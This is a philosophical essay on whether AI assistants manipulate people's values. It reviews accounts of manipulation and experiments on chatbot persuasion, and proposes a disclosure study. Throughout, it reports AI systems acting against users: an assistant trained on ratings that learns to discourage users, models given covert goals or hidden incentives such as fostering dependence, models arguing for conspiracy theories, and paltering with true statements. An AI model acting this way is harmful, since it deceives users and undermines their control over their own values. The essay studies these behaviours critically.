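### Manipulation that nobody intended

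Renzo holds that manipulation has to be intentional. If a maid had accidentally left Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room, Othello might have drawn the same false conclusion, but the maid wouldn't have manipulated him. On his view, the principal whose options shrank may not have been manipulated either. Her assistant kept describing the forests as a lost cause, but perhaps nobody told it to.

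Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain how such behaviour can arise. A language model learns from human writing, some of which is manipulative, and may imitate it. Training can also reward manipulation, because a system that learns from people's approval may get more of it by influencing those people. Suppose users who had given up on the forests argued less with the assistant and rated it more highly. Training on those ratings would favour discouraging answers, even if nobody at the company had thought about forests.

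Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI in terms of four features.

- Incentive: the system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so increases its reward during training.
- Intent: the system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect some objective. This doesn't imply that it has a mind, and it doesn't excuse its designers.
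- Covertness: this is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: on the definition they discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

Harm is the least useful of these to the principals. Comparing the woman with her earlier self won't show whether the assistant harmed her, because people's values change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system. But that could mean using a rival assistant or using none, and someone would still have to decide whether the difference was bad. The principals would then be arguing again about whether housing matters more than forests.

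Covertness is more promising, though it is hard to measure. Asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes, and even the designers may not know what strategies a system has learned. It is also unclear what has to be hidden. The woman knew that she was talking to an AI and could see every word it wrote, but she didn't know that her ratings, and other people's, had shaped what it said. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They reason that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. Janice's guilt trip seems to be a counterexample, since her father openly made her feel guilty without forcing her to do anything.

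A test for manipulation might look for a training incentive instead of an intention. Investigators can examine how a company trained its assistant, but they have no agreed way to measure what the assistant intends. An incentive can also explain why a behaviour became a habit. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system may never act on an incentive, perhaps because it had too little training. It may also manipulate people without an incentive, since even a system with random settings could do so by chance. And incentives to influence people are often harmless. A system that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs.

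A better substitute might be to test whether the behaviour depends on its results. Carroll and colleagues mention a proposal to treat a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. Investigators could retrain a copy of the assistant so that discouraging remarks no longer improved its ratings. If the copy stopped making the remarks, that would be evidence that the original made them because of their effect on users, which is much of what people mean by calling an influence deliberate. If the remarks continued, the assistant might just be repeating gloomy articles about forests.

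Intentional manipulation normally involves somebody who wanted the outcome, and even the first result would leave that out. The ratings rewarded contentment, and the woman's new concern for housing was a by-product. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, describe a proposal to treat some online manipulation as emergent. Systems that maximise engagement can produce it without any individual intending it, much as a crowd produces a collective action.

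Other accounts don't require the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests, in the spirit of Klenk's account, that an algorithm might count as manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. The woman's complaint would then be that the developer trained the assistant on ratings without checking whether highly rated answers gave users good reasons. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk starts from the victim's side, arguing that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense, and that technology can bring this about whether or not it has intentions. This account resembles Enoch's criterion for adaptive preferences, and both need to specify which injustices count and how they must operate.

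### What developers and lawmakers forbid

Developers and legislators have had to write rules without waiting for a definition. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency, which matches the traditional account of manipulation. But it allows appeals to emotion and self-interest when they are accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's idea that emotions should suit the situation. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. Because this makes hidden influence evidence of manipulation rather than part of its definition, nagging and guilt trips are not counterexamples to the constitution's approach.

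The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, said that assistants should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Examples of steering included psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selective emphasis or omission. This rule most resembles the trickery account, because it covers misdirected attention as well as false belief. An assistant that left the forest off a list to win support for housing would violate it. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant that had merely picked up a habit of discouraging people, because it is unclear whether a habit is an agenda.

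Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act combines several accounts. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques meet two conditions. They must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The reference to subliminal techniques resembles the literal version of bypassing, the reference to deceptive ones resembles trickery, and the condition about informed decisions is close to Renzo's interference with responding to reasons. Because the article covers effects as well as objectives, it partly avoids the problem of intention, though the word "purposefully" partly reintroduces it.

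The condition about harm makes the article a poor guide to weights. A man who comes to prefer housing after a secretly slanted conversation may be no worse off himself, and a regulator might not regard a smaller forest fund as significant harm. All three standards are also about how an AI or a company should behave, so they don't settle what to do about a user's new value, even when an assistant has broken one of them.

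### From a wrong to a void value

People often infer from "they manipulated him" that "his vote shouldn't count", but this needs an argument, partly because manipulation isn't always wrong. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would think he acted rightly overall, even if they would have preferred him to find another way. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation as such doesn't even count against an action, because no objectionable feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation.

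The usual explanations of why manipulation is wrong, when it is, concern the manipulator. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers two. The Kantian explanation is that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The welfarist explanation is that it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who know less. The Kantian explanation comes closer to implying that a manipulated value isn't the person's own. But Sarah Buss has argued that manipulated people still make their own choices, and would have chosen the same way if natural events had produced the same evidence.

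Renzo tests this with three versions of a story. In each, Bianca has excellent evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she tries to kill him to save his victims. Clint is innocent. In the first version, Al has faked the evidence because he dislikes Clint. In the second, an optical illusion has misled her. In the third, Al has made an honest mistake and passed it on. Bianca reasons equally well in all three, so Renzo grants that she is equally responsible. Yet it seems to matter that Al manipulated her in the first.

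His explanation is that Al wronged Bianca and owes her protection from the consequences. If Clint can defend himself by harming either of them, he should harm Al. If he can stop the attack only by harming Bianca, she is as liable as she would be in the other two versions. Renzo extends the principle beyond violence. Someone who manipulates you into buying needlessly expensive insurance owes you the difference, and someone who manipulates you into falling out with your family should help repair the relationship.

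We can vary the case of the man with the rigged assistant in the same way, by imagining that a faulty search filter showed another forest supporter the same one-sided material and she too came to prefer housing. If the man's value is void because of the state the rigging left his reasoning in, hers is void too, and so are countless values people hold because they chose a poor newspaper. If hers counts, the reason for discounting his must be that the operator wronged him. Renzo's principle explains why the operator should be held liable, perhaps heavily, but it doesn't show that the man's value is defective.

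Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, but this doesn't supply the missing step. Consent is a permission that one person gives another, so a surgeon who lied to get it has no right to operate, even if the patient's desire for surgery is real. In contract law, fraud typically makes a contract voidable, not automatically invalid, so the deceived party may cancel it or keep it. If manipulated values were treated this way, the principals would have to decide who held that option, because the man isn't the only one with something to lose.

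The most promising argument concerns equal say. Each principal controls a tenth of the outcome because each is supposed to decide what that tenth supports. In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Renzo says that a manipulator takes over people's practical agency and makes it serve his ends. If the operator chose the conclusion and used the man's deliberation to reach it, counting the conversion lets the operator direct a tenth that the bargain never gave him. The remaining forest supporters can accept that the man's support for housing is his own and still object that the operator shouldn't gain from how he produced it.

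Their position is like that of a psychiatrist in an example by Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a hospital bed pretends to be suicidal and fools a police officer, who asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the pretence, but the hospital's rules require her to grant the officer's request. The malingerer has used the officer and the rule to get what he wants from her, without anyone tampering with her beliefs. An operator who knows that every conversion moves a tenth of the budget can use the reweighting rule in the same way.

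One objection is that honest persuaders also gain influence over other people's tenths. An eloquent housing supporter who wins over four colleagues changes the outcome far more than her own tenth could. The reply is that her colleagues could examine what she offered and turn it down, whereas the operator hid the fact the man most needed to do the same. So the argument from equal say still needs some account of manipulation, but only a modest one that identifies influences that deprive people of a fair chance to refuse.

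The argument is also much weaker when nobody intended the influence. If the woman's assistant discouraged her only because contented users gave better ratings, no one was trying to direct her tenth. The developer may owe her an apology and the forest supporters money, but discounting her vote would need a different justification. The obvious one is that the assistant gave her a false picture of her options, but that would apply equally to honest errors, which people often make without losing their say.

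Making "manipulated" a reason for discounting votes is also dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Sarah Skwire's criticism of two economists who, she thought, were too ready to see manipulation when poorer people made choices the economists found irrational. Forest supporters will be tempted to see manipulation whenever someone switches to favoring housing. This is another reason to trust people by default, as Quante proposes, until there is good reason to doubt a particular case.

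### The accounts applied to the four converts

The accounts agree about open argument and, with one exception for fanatics, about concealed steering. The principal who heard both sides could see and check the considerations, but the man with the rigged assistant couldn't, because his operator had secretly slanted it.

They disagree most about shrunken options. If an operator ordered the discouraging remarks, her case is as clear as his. In the table's version, training produced the remarks and nobody intended them. Renzo and Noggle then cannot identify a manipulator, while Klenk's approach still gives grounds to condemn the developer's carelessness.

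Delegated judgement mostly doesn't count as manipulation, since the man knew what he was doing and asked for it. Under Klenk's account, he has some grounds for complaint if the assistant, or the company behind it, aimed to get his agreement and didn't care whether its bare verdicts showed him any reasons. If the assistant merely answered his questions, it had no such aim. Sunstein's definition could support either conclusion, because respecting someone's capacity to choose might mean accepting his decision to delegate or encouraging him to think for himself. The table omits pressure accounts because none of the four routes counts as manipulation under them.

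| Route | Hidden influence (Susser and others) | Interference with reasons (Renzo) | Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Careless influence (Klenk) | Disrespect for deliberative choice (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | No | No | No | No, if the method was meant to show her reasons | No |
| Concealed steering | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the operator thought the slant fair | Yes | Yes |
| Shrunken options, unintended | Probably | No | No | Yes, if the developer's carelessness counts | Probably |
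| Delegated judgement | No | No | No | Only if someone aimed at his agreement | Unclear |

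## Can the person whose values changed judge the change?

Even if everyone agrees that an operator manipulated a principal, someone still has to decide whether the principal's new value is his own. Under several of the main tests, the answer depends on the principal himself. Frankfurt would ask whether he identifies with the value, Christman whether he would be alienated from it if he knew its history, and Colburn whether he could still hold it if he knew why he held it. All three tests rely on the man as he is now, after his conversations with the assistant.

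The same conversations can change both what someone values and how he judges those values. Suppose the assistant persuades him to favor housing by getting him to compare projects by how many people they help this year. If he later reviews his change of mind, he will probably use that same standard and favor housing again, even if he is sincere and careful.

A defender of present endorsement can reply that standards, like values, always have outside causes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI influence automatically disqualifies a person's judgement. But it leaves open how far an AI can move people's judgement, how long the effect lasts, and whether people can correct for it when they find out. Several recent experiments bear on these questions.

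### Moral ratings that moved and stayed moved

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. In each of eight rounds, a participant read about someone behaving badly, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job poorly, and rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9. The participant then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the behaviour again.

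In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds, the control rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight behaviours again.

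| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards stricter ratings | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards more lenient ratings | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These are averages for the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, on different behaviours. Among all 47, the ratings that it pushed down went from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

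The chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral coach, to raise considerations mainly through questions, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. To make people stricter, it brought up things like foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives, and to make them more lenient, it brought up the pressures on the wrongdoer and the chance of putting things right. Participants whose ratings moved therefore probably came away with reasons for their new ratings that they could easily have recalled if asked to review the change. Nobody asked them to, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have stood by the change.

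Teng and colleagues infer from ratings that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. After each round, participants rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing it was, and the persuasive and neutral chatbots scored about the same. But someone can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still find it likeable and convincing.

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect. Regression to the mean happens because, if a first rating is unusually high partly by accident, the next one is likely to be closer to the middle whatever happens in between. To check for it, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Straight after the conversations, neither set had moved significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had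 pushed had moved in both directions.

The two-week result is harder to interpret. The high control ratings also fell between the second and third ratings, without any persuasion, so part of the lasting fall from 7.49 to 6.97 might have happened anyway. Teng and colleagues point out that the ratings the chatbot had pushed down held steady over the same period. This is some evidence that the effect lasted, but it doesn't show how far apart the two sets of ratings were at the end.

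The experiment also can't show whether a balanced discussion of the same behaviour would have moderated extreme ratings too, because the control conversations were about unrelated topics. And revising a judgement of one manager is a smaller change than coming to care about housing instead of forests. Even participants' views about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed only slightly and inconsistently.

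An AI can also shift people's priorities even when it is told not to advocate any values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had also been told not to recommend a decision. The others read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced. On a standard values questionnaire, those who had talked to an AI then gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had read the list. By the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Participants' opinions of the AI didn't predict how far their priorities had moved, so asking people what they thought of an assistant is a poor way to find out whether it influenced them.

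### Why regret misses the changes that succeed

*Who's in Charge?* looked for distorted judgement outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. It treats a value judgement as inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values, meaning the deeper principles that guide her across many situations. Its main example is very close to the dispute between the ten principals. Someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows that the forest is ecologically important, but a conversation with an AI unconsciously pressures her into thinking that economic needs should come first. She has her facts right, but the judgement isn't authentically hers. (The pressure could equally go the other way.)

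People's values are hard to see in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, this meant that users were handing the judgement over to the AI. A Claude model graded the conversations. In the severe cases, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, users systematically outsourced their moral judgement, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance". The users typically asked outright for a verdict and rarely argued with it.

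The researchers also looked for distortion that had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no distorted value judgements.

The last result is weak evidence, because the method relied on users to voice regret or some other complaint. To regret a change, a person needs a standard by which it looks bad. If a conversation changes only what she supports, she may still recognize by her old standard that something has gone wrong. If it changes the standard as well, she will see nothing to regret. We would expect the same lack of complaint from someone the AI never influenced, or someone who changed her mind for excellent reasons, so it can't help us tell the three cases apart.

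Distorted beliefs are easier to find without the user's help than distorted values. Most users who adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed kept believing them and expressed no regret, but the researchers could still see that the beliefs were far-fetched and that people were acting on them. There is no similar way to check whether someone is right to put housing first.

Approval is no better as a guide. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. This was true for value judgements, beliefs and actions. Users gave well below average ratings to conversations with some value judgements that the classifier counted as actually distorted, but this isn't surprising because regret was one of the signs the classifier used. A developer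 who trained an assistant to avoid causing regret would reward it for leaving people's values alone, but also for changing them so smoothly that nobody minded.

### Telling people about the influence

If people can't detect an influence themselves, perhaps someone else can tell them of it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell, and colleagues tested this with an AI writing assistant that suggested how to continue people's sentences. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments.

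In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions from an AI assistant, about 24 words at a time and all favouring the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those who wrote without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect. About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues,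 2023) had found a similar influence on opinions about social media in an earlier experiment with 1,506 people.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand so they could measure how far each person moved. They told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others straight after it. Both groups shifted towards the assistant's position as much as people who were told nothing about the bias. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

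The people who heard about the bias afterwards were in roughly the position that Christman and Colburn ask us to imagine. They knew something about where their opinions had come from and kept those opinions. On a simple reading, the opinions pass both tests.

Williams-Ceci mentions several other explanations. One is that people infer what they think from what they have just written, in which case participants who consulted their own convictions were partly consulting the assistant's sentences. Another is that the assistant's arguments were easier to remember. Under either explanation, the assistant would influence people's reflection as well as their opinions, and learning about the bias wouldn't undo that influence. The experiments weren't designed to show which explanation is right, or whether the shift lasts. They also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

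Telling people that an assistant was biased also informs them much less than telling them exactly what it got wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first of their four experiments, this raised average belief by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to well below where it had started.

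This is encouraging, but it concerned factual beliefs, and the correction came immediately. The correction also told people that the AI had misled them and gave them arguments against what it had said, so we can't tell which one worked. People ended up more sceptical than they began. They may have learned something about the theory, or the second AI may have pushed them too far the other way.

Disclosure can also bias people's judgment. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about economic questions on which they disagreed with most academic economists. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. The most strongly worded warning reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28 per cent and made people argue back more, even though the arguments were for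 views that economists generally accept. Similarly, a principal who abandons housing after learning of a secret instruction may be showing what he really values, or he may just be angry with the operator.

### Which self, or which outsider?

If the changed person is a doubtful judge, the person she was before could judge instead. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries makes her easier to satisfy than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up asking for fast food and feeling content. The original Alice would have been horrified, and siding with her would protect Alice from this kind of influence. But it would also prevent her from ever legitimately changing her mind, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Among the ten principals, it would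 rule out the new values of both the woman who heard open argument and the man with the rigged assistant, since both used to put forests first.

A person's earlier self is better placed to judge the methods that might change their values than the conclusions they might reach. Before anyone changes sides, the principals could each say which kinds of influence they would accept. Someone who supports forests could agree to count conversions brought about by open argument but not by secret instructions, without knowing which conversions will happen. Such statements can't cover methods that nobody has thought of, and Alice's original instruction shows that people may restrict themselves more than they later have reason to want.

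Carroll and colleagues also consider judging the change by the values a person would have come to hold without the AI. This standard allows for her values to develop, but it rules out any improvement the AI could bring about, and nobody can observe what those values would have been.

The present self looks like a better judge if someone shows her the full record, including the assistant's instructions and what it left out. She still has the authority to say what she cares about, and nothing is hidden from her. But if the assistant changed her standards, she will judge the record by the changed standards. Months of conversation are also too long to reread, so someone has to summarise them, and an AI that wrote the summary would have another opportunity to influence her.

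Asking her again after some time without the AI would help with influences that fade, like the one Rahman and colleagues found. It would help less with lasting influences, like the one Teng and colleagues report, and these do the most to change a shared target. Waiting can even make a change harder to reverse. *Constructive Alignment* explains that people who have made a choice often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preferences were weak. A principal who has voted for housing and spent a month defending her vote may be more attached to it for that reason alone.

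Time away from the assistant is most useful for the man who delegated his judgement to it. There is little to disclose to him, because he knew he was adopting its answers. But if he has to explain without its help why housing matters more than forests, he will find out whether he has reasons.

An outsider who never used the assistant hasn't been influenced by it, unlike these selves after the change, and is probably the best person to find out what instructions it had and what it omitted. But an outsider is much less able to say what a principal really cares about, and may substitute his own views about forests. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that somebody has to choose which set of values to treat as correct, and that this choice is itself a value judgement. Not every outsider is independent, either. *Who's in Charge?* used a Claude model to grade conversations with Claude. More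 than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human grader's, which is good evidence that it could recognise delegation, but not that it or the human graders could recognise an authentic value.

One option is to require all the judges to agree. Carroll and colleagues propose something similar for AI behaviour, allowing it only if it turns out at least as well as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. They admit that doing nothing may then be the only option. For the ten principals, this requirement would rule out nearly every conversion, because a convert's earlier self by definition preferred the other cause.

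It seems better to divide the work between an outsider and the principal. The outsider finds out what happened. Once the principal knows this and has spent some time away from the assistant, she says what she values. Her answer deserves less trust the more the influence still affects her judgement at that point, and an experiment could measure this effect.

### Disclose the influence, then ask again

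The experiment would need about 8,000 people with no stake in a real budget, or 1,000 in each of its eight groups.

1. A few weeks before any conversation, participants divide an imaginary budget between forests and housing, assuming that a pound does equal good in either. They do this twice, because people's answers vary even when nobody has tried to influence them.
2. Researchers assign each person at random to one of two assistants. One has a secret instruction to favour housing, and the other presents both sides. Everyone then divides the budget again.
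3. The researchers split each group at random into four. One part learns what instructions the assistant had, another reads the best case for forests, a third gets both, and the last gets neither.
4. Everyone divides the budget immediately afterwards and once more a month later, without discussing the subject with an AI in between. The researchers then tell all of them everything.

The third step separates two things that Costello and colleagues combined, disclosing the influence and supplying the other side of the argument.

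A simple measure of the result is the proportion of the shift that people reverse. Let B be the average share for forests at the start, S the share after the slanted assistant, and D the share after the disclosure. The proportion reversed is

(D − S)/(B − S).

If the average goes from 60 to 40 and then back to 55, people have reversed 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the shift. By this measure, participants in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues reversed about 1.4 times their original shift (19.2 divided by 13.6), while the participants Williams-Ceci and colleagues told about the bias reversed roughly none of theirs.

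Suppose learning about the secret instruction is enough to make people favor forests again. Then their support for housing depended on not knowing about the instruction, and by their own judgment they no longer hold that value. Some of them may only be angry at having been fooled, so their answers a month later matter more than their immediate ones. The researchers could also falsely tell a few people who used the balanced assistant that it was rigged, then correct this soon after. If these people stop supporting housing too, resentment explains part of the effect.

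If people return to their earlier view only after reading the case for forests, the problem was that they had heard one side. That is a reason to give a principal the missing material before counting her vote. It is a less specific complaint against the operator, though, because a poor newspaper or an honest mistake could have had the same effect.

The result is hardest to interpret when people learn everything and still prefer housing. They may have found good reasons of their own, or the assistant may have shaped the judgement they use to assess those reasons. Interviewing them can't show which, but comparing them with the group that used the balanced assistant can help. Suppose that a month after full disclosure, 500 out of 1,000 people who used the slanted assistant put housing first, compared with 400 out of 1,000 who used the balanced one. The groups were alike at the start and have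 now seen both sides, so the slanted assistant probably caused the difference. At least 100 or so of the 500 would not have put housing first if they had used the balanced assistant, even though all 500 sincerely endorse housing and know how they came to that view.

That would be direct evidence that an AI can shape people's reflection in a way that disclosure doesn't correct. It would also show how much an operator could gain even after everyone found out. With a gap of ten percentage points, he would gain, on average, a tenth of each steered principal's tenth of the budget, or one per cent of the whole. If there were no gap, the informed present self would be a fair judge of this kind of influence, and the principals could trust her answer more.

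A defender of present endorsement could accept a gap and still count all 500 votes, just as he would count values that came from a one-sided newspaper. This position has some force, especially since no one could tell from the results which 100 people the slanted assistant had made the difference for.

For the same reason, the experiment can't settle the case of a single principal. If the man with the rigged assistant learns about the instruction, reads the case for forests and favors forests again a month later, there is little left to argue about. If he still favors housing, his answer is better evidence than before. How much better depends on the size of the gap, which nobody has yet measured for this kind of change.

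## Does changing minds by argument respect rational agency?

The principal who followed the open argument has done well on every test so far, and her change looks legitimate because she weighed reasons. But the man with the rigged assistant also weighed reasons, and an operator who learns that reasons persuade people will tell his assistant to offer reasons.

On one view, a person's new value is legitimate if she considered the arguments for it and found them convincing. Who supplied the arguments and what they hoped to gain don't matter on this view, because neither affects whether an argument is sound.

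The opposing view is that someone can undermine a person's rational agency even while appealing to her reason. An assistant with a fixed conclusion can choose which true things to mention, tailor them to the reader, and produce more for as long as she keeps reading. Each argument may be sound, and the fault is in how the assistant chose them, which she can't see. Moti Gorin, in a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, says that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons" and that it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality to do so.

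Suppose she starts at even odds about which cause would do more good by her own standards, and each independent fact in favour of housing should raise the odds for housing by a fifth. After 25 such facts, the odds are 1.2²⁵, or about 95 to 1. If 25 equally strong facts favour forests, hearing all 50 would have left her at even odds. She drew the right conclusion from each fact, and her only mistake was to treat the 25 she heard as a fair sample.

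### Facts do much of the persuading

An AI can realistically present 25 facts in one conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The researchers had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale.

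The models received one of eight instructions at random. Those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, while those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Telling models to recast the issue in moral terms worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the user added less than one point, which makes tailoring the least convincing part of the case against AI persuasion so far. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of checkable claims explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions. This estimate calls for some caution because instructions that increased the number of claims may also have changed other things about the conversations.

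Defenders of argument can point to earlier work on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and a model responded to the evidence they gave for it. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, a large drop for a brief correction. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to theories about unfolding events, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

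To find out why the conversation works, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) removed its features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, and all but one of the other versions did about as well.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
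| Researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |

The comparisons could detect only large differences, so the warning may have weakened the effect a little. Even so, people seem to have responded mainly to the content. In a reanalysis of the 2024 data, people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their views more, as one would expect if they were weighing reasons.

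The short replies contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well, which is some evidence against the idea that AI persuades by sheer volume. Wearing people down over several turns can't be the main explanation either, because in the second experiment a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. Perhaps a few good rebuttals are enough when someone has named the evidence for a theory, whereas a political question has no decisive fact, so further points keep adding to the effect. The choice between forests and housing is more like the political questions.

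### The same method works for falsehoods

People can respond to what look like reasons without being able to tell good ones from bad. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories with some participants and against them with others. In their first experiment, which used a model with its safeguards removed, arguing against the theories lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for them raised it by an amount that was not significantly different. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against, and as more informative. A principal's sincere report that she heard good arguments is therefore weak evidence that she did.

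The true side had some advantage. Arguing against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved 7 per cent that far.

Making a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate, even if nobody intends that. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the models' claims and rated 81 per cent as accurate overall. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the proportion was 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than a source of persuasion, because when the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

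A rule against false claims may only partly solve the problem. Costello and colleagues tested such a rule by telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Of the claims it made in support of conspiracy theories, the share that were false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of the conversations the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Costello and colleagues think the model still raised belief by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

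### Arguing with a hidden aim

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to separate manipulative tactics from their results. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and was instructed either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

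On public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions called for such tactics, and 8.8 per cent contained one when they didn't. Both versions of the model generally had more effect than the cards, with no significant difference between the two versions. In the other subjects, the explicitly manipulative version did better on some measures, such as strengthening people's existing views about investments and getting them to switch supplements.

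The model lost little persuasive effect on policy when it gave up most of its manipulative tactics, but this doesn't show that rational argument was enough, because the gentler version still hid its goal and argued for one side. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion requires transparent goals. The eight tactics they counted include guilt, fear and false urgency, but not omitting the other side's case, so a model that listed only true points in favour of housing could have scored zero. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a chatbot adds to slanted material but not how much the slant matters.

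In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or whether to put their career ahead of their quality of life. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on it. In others its hidden incentive was benign, or it had none.

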